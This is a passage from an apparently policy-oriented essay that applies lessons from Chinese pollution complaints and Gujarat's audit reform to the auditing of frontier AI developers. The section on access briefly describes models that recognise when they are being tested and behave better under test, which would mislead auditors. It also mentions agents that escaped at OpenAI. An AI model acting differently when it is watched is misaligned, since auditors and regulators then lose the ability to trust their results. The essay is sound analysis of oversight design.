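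*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) tested whether citizens could get regulators to act on information the regulators already had. For eight months the researchers checked the data daily for violations. If a plant in a treatment group had broken a limit the day before, a volunteer complained, either privately to the regulator or the company, or publicly to the regulator on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. The volunteers did not complain about plants in the control group. They responded to nearly 3,000 violations.

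Public complaints cut violations by more than 60 percent compared with the control group. Sulphur dioxide concentrations in the plants' emissions fell by 12.2 percent, and a standard measure of water pollution fell by 3.7 percent. Private complaints with essentially the same wording cut violations by only about 25 percent. As in Gujarat, the improvement came mainly from the worst offenders.

Since the wording was so similar, the difference must come largely from the audience. The researchers tested this by adding ten "likes" and "shares" to some of the Weibo posts, which otherwise averaged less than one. Regulators were 40 percent more likely to reply to the boosted posts and nearly 65 percent more likely to investigate on site. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints shifted officials' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest over pollution.

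Regulators did not appear to neglect other plants when they responded to complaints. The researchers tested this by assigning 95 percent of monitored plants to receive complaints after a violation in 60 percent of cities, and 70 percent of plants in the rest. If regulators with a fixed number of staff had only shifted their attention between plants, the plants not assigned to receive complaints would have done worse in the cities with the higher share. They did no worse, and possibly a little better. Sulphur dioxide in the surrounding air was also 3.5 percent lower in those cities, although that estimate is only weakly significant.

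Most of the pollution data comes from monitors at the plants, which plants may be tempted to tamper with. Buntaine and colleagues looked for signs that complaints had led to manipulation and found none. It is less clear how long the effect would last. Ten likes made a difference when a typical post had none, but they might not if posts about every violation drew many likes. The effect may also depend on Chinese officials' particular fear of unrest, although an elected American attorney general also has reasons to pay attention to public anger.

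The complaints worked because the volunteers could cite a pollution measurement and a legal limit, while New York job applicants had neither a measurement nor a limit to cite. The Midas Project's public accusation against OpenAI was closer to the Chinese complaints, but it rested on a disputed interpretation of a document. Laws that required developers to publish dated test results and incident reports in a standard form would give outside groups more evidence for complaints. Even then, people would probably complain most about the chatbots they use and least about models that developers run only internally.

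### Can a second auditor repeat an AI safety test?

The Gujarat reform depended on repeat measurements. Two technicians with the same instrument at the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that one of them was careless or dishonest. AI safety tests are less settled, so two honest auditors can easily disagree.

Suppose a model succeeds at a cyberattack in one attempt out of 100. An auditor who lets it try ten times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no success, and would then report that the model can't do it. A second auditor who allows 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one success. The gap could widen further if the second auditor also gave the model better instructions or tools. If the state paid a bonus for matching the second result, as Gujarat did for pollution audits, it would penalise the first auditor for having a smaller budget.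 Auditors might also start copying each other's methods, including bad ones.

The state could reduce this problem by requiring in advance that every test use the same model version, tools and number of attempts. But a fixed test is easier for a developer to prepare for, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant, whereas the frontier laws mostly let developers set their own thresholds.

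Some of an AI auditor's work is easy to repeat, though. A second auditor can check whether the developer ran the tests it promised in its framework, how many hours outside testers spent on a model, and whether monitoring was on during a particular week. If an audit report contained 50 such findings and the auditor had made up five, re-checking ten at random (20 percent, as in Gujarat) would catch at least one fabrication about 69 percent of the time. That risk would probably deter an auditor with a reputation to lose.

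### Who should choose and pay AI auditors

Under Illinois's audit requirement, developers choose and pay their own auditors, much as Gujarat's plants did. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The state could instead choose the auditors and pay them from a common fund, perhaps by raising the charge it already imposes on large frontier developers.

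Random assignment is harder for AI because there are few auditors to choose from. Gujarat had several dozen certified firms, while only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and some of them also do paid work for developers or hire from them. After the state excludes those with a conflict of interest, only one or two may be left. There are also few customers. If five developers buy audits, an auditor who offends one of them risks losing a fifth of its possible customers, so paying auditors from a common fund is more valuable for AI than it was for textile plants.

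A small market might help, because a scandal would do more damage to a well-known auditor. Duflo and colleagues consider this possibility, but point out that even very concentrated markets in American finance have not kept reports reliable without oversight. They also suggest assignments of more than a year for auditors who need a long time to learn a client's affairs. That seems right for AI, where an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems.

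Research on AI auditing has moved in a similar direction. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Deborah Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that audits are unlikely to make companies accountable unless legislators pay attention to how the audit system is designed. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Miles Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that could withstand an attempt to deceive the auditor. Such a scale would at least stop a developer from presenting a two-week review as equivalent to a year of close inspection.

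### Access, and models that recognise a test

An AI auditor needs much more from a company than a pollution inspector, who can take an air sample with a ladder and permission to climb it. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that questioning a model from outside is not enough for a rigorous audit. They want auditors to be able to examine a model's internal workings, retrain it, and read the developer's documents and internal test results. Retraining is particularly useful because it can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.

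*Frontier AI Auditing* likewise calls for deep but secure access to information that companies don't publish. Developers reasonably object that every outsider with access to a model's weights is another person who could leak them. Auditors can reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises and computers, but the developer then controls the equipment. The limits on the outside review of OpenAI's escaped agents showed that the scope of access matters as much as its depth.

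Surprise visits may also work less well for AI. In Gujarat, auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters just for that day, but unannounced re-checks could catch this. A boiler can't detect an inspection, whereas a language model may recognize a test from its text. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could mislead both an honest auditor and an honest re-checker, and their matching results would seem to confirm each other.

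Auditors can partly get around this by comparing a model's behaviour under test with records of its behaviour in real use, which test scripts can't affect. Those records contain users' private conversations, so the law would have to specify who may read them and in what form. Auditors also can't make this comparison until the developer has started using the model.

Better audits would still need to be backed by penalties large enough to deter violations. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and only the plants at real risk of this penalty reduced their pollution after auditors began reporting honestly. A large frontier developer could pay Illinois's maximum penalty for a violation out of a few days' revenue. Even if an auditor chosen by the state, paid from a common fund and given full access reported every broken promise accurately, the developer could still decide that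 keeping its promises costs more than breaking them.
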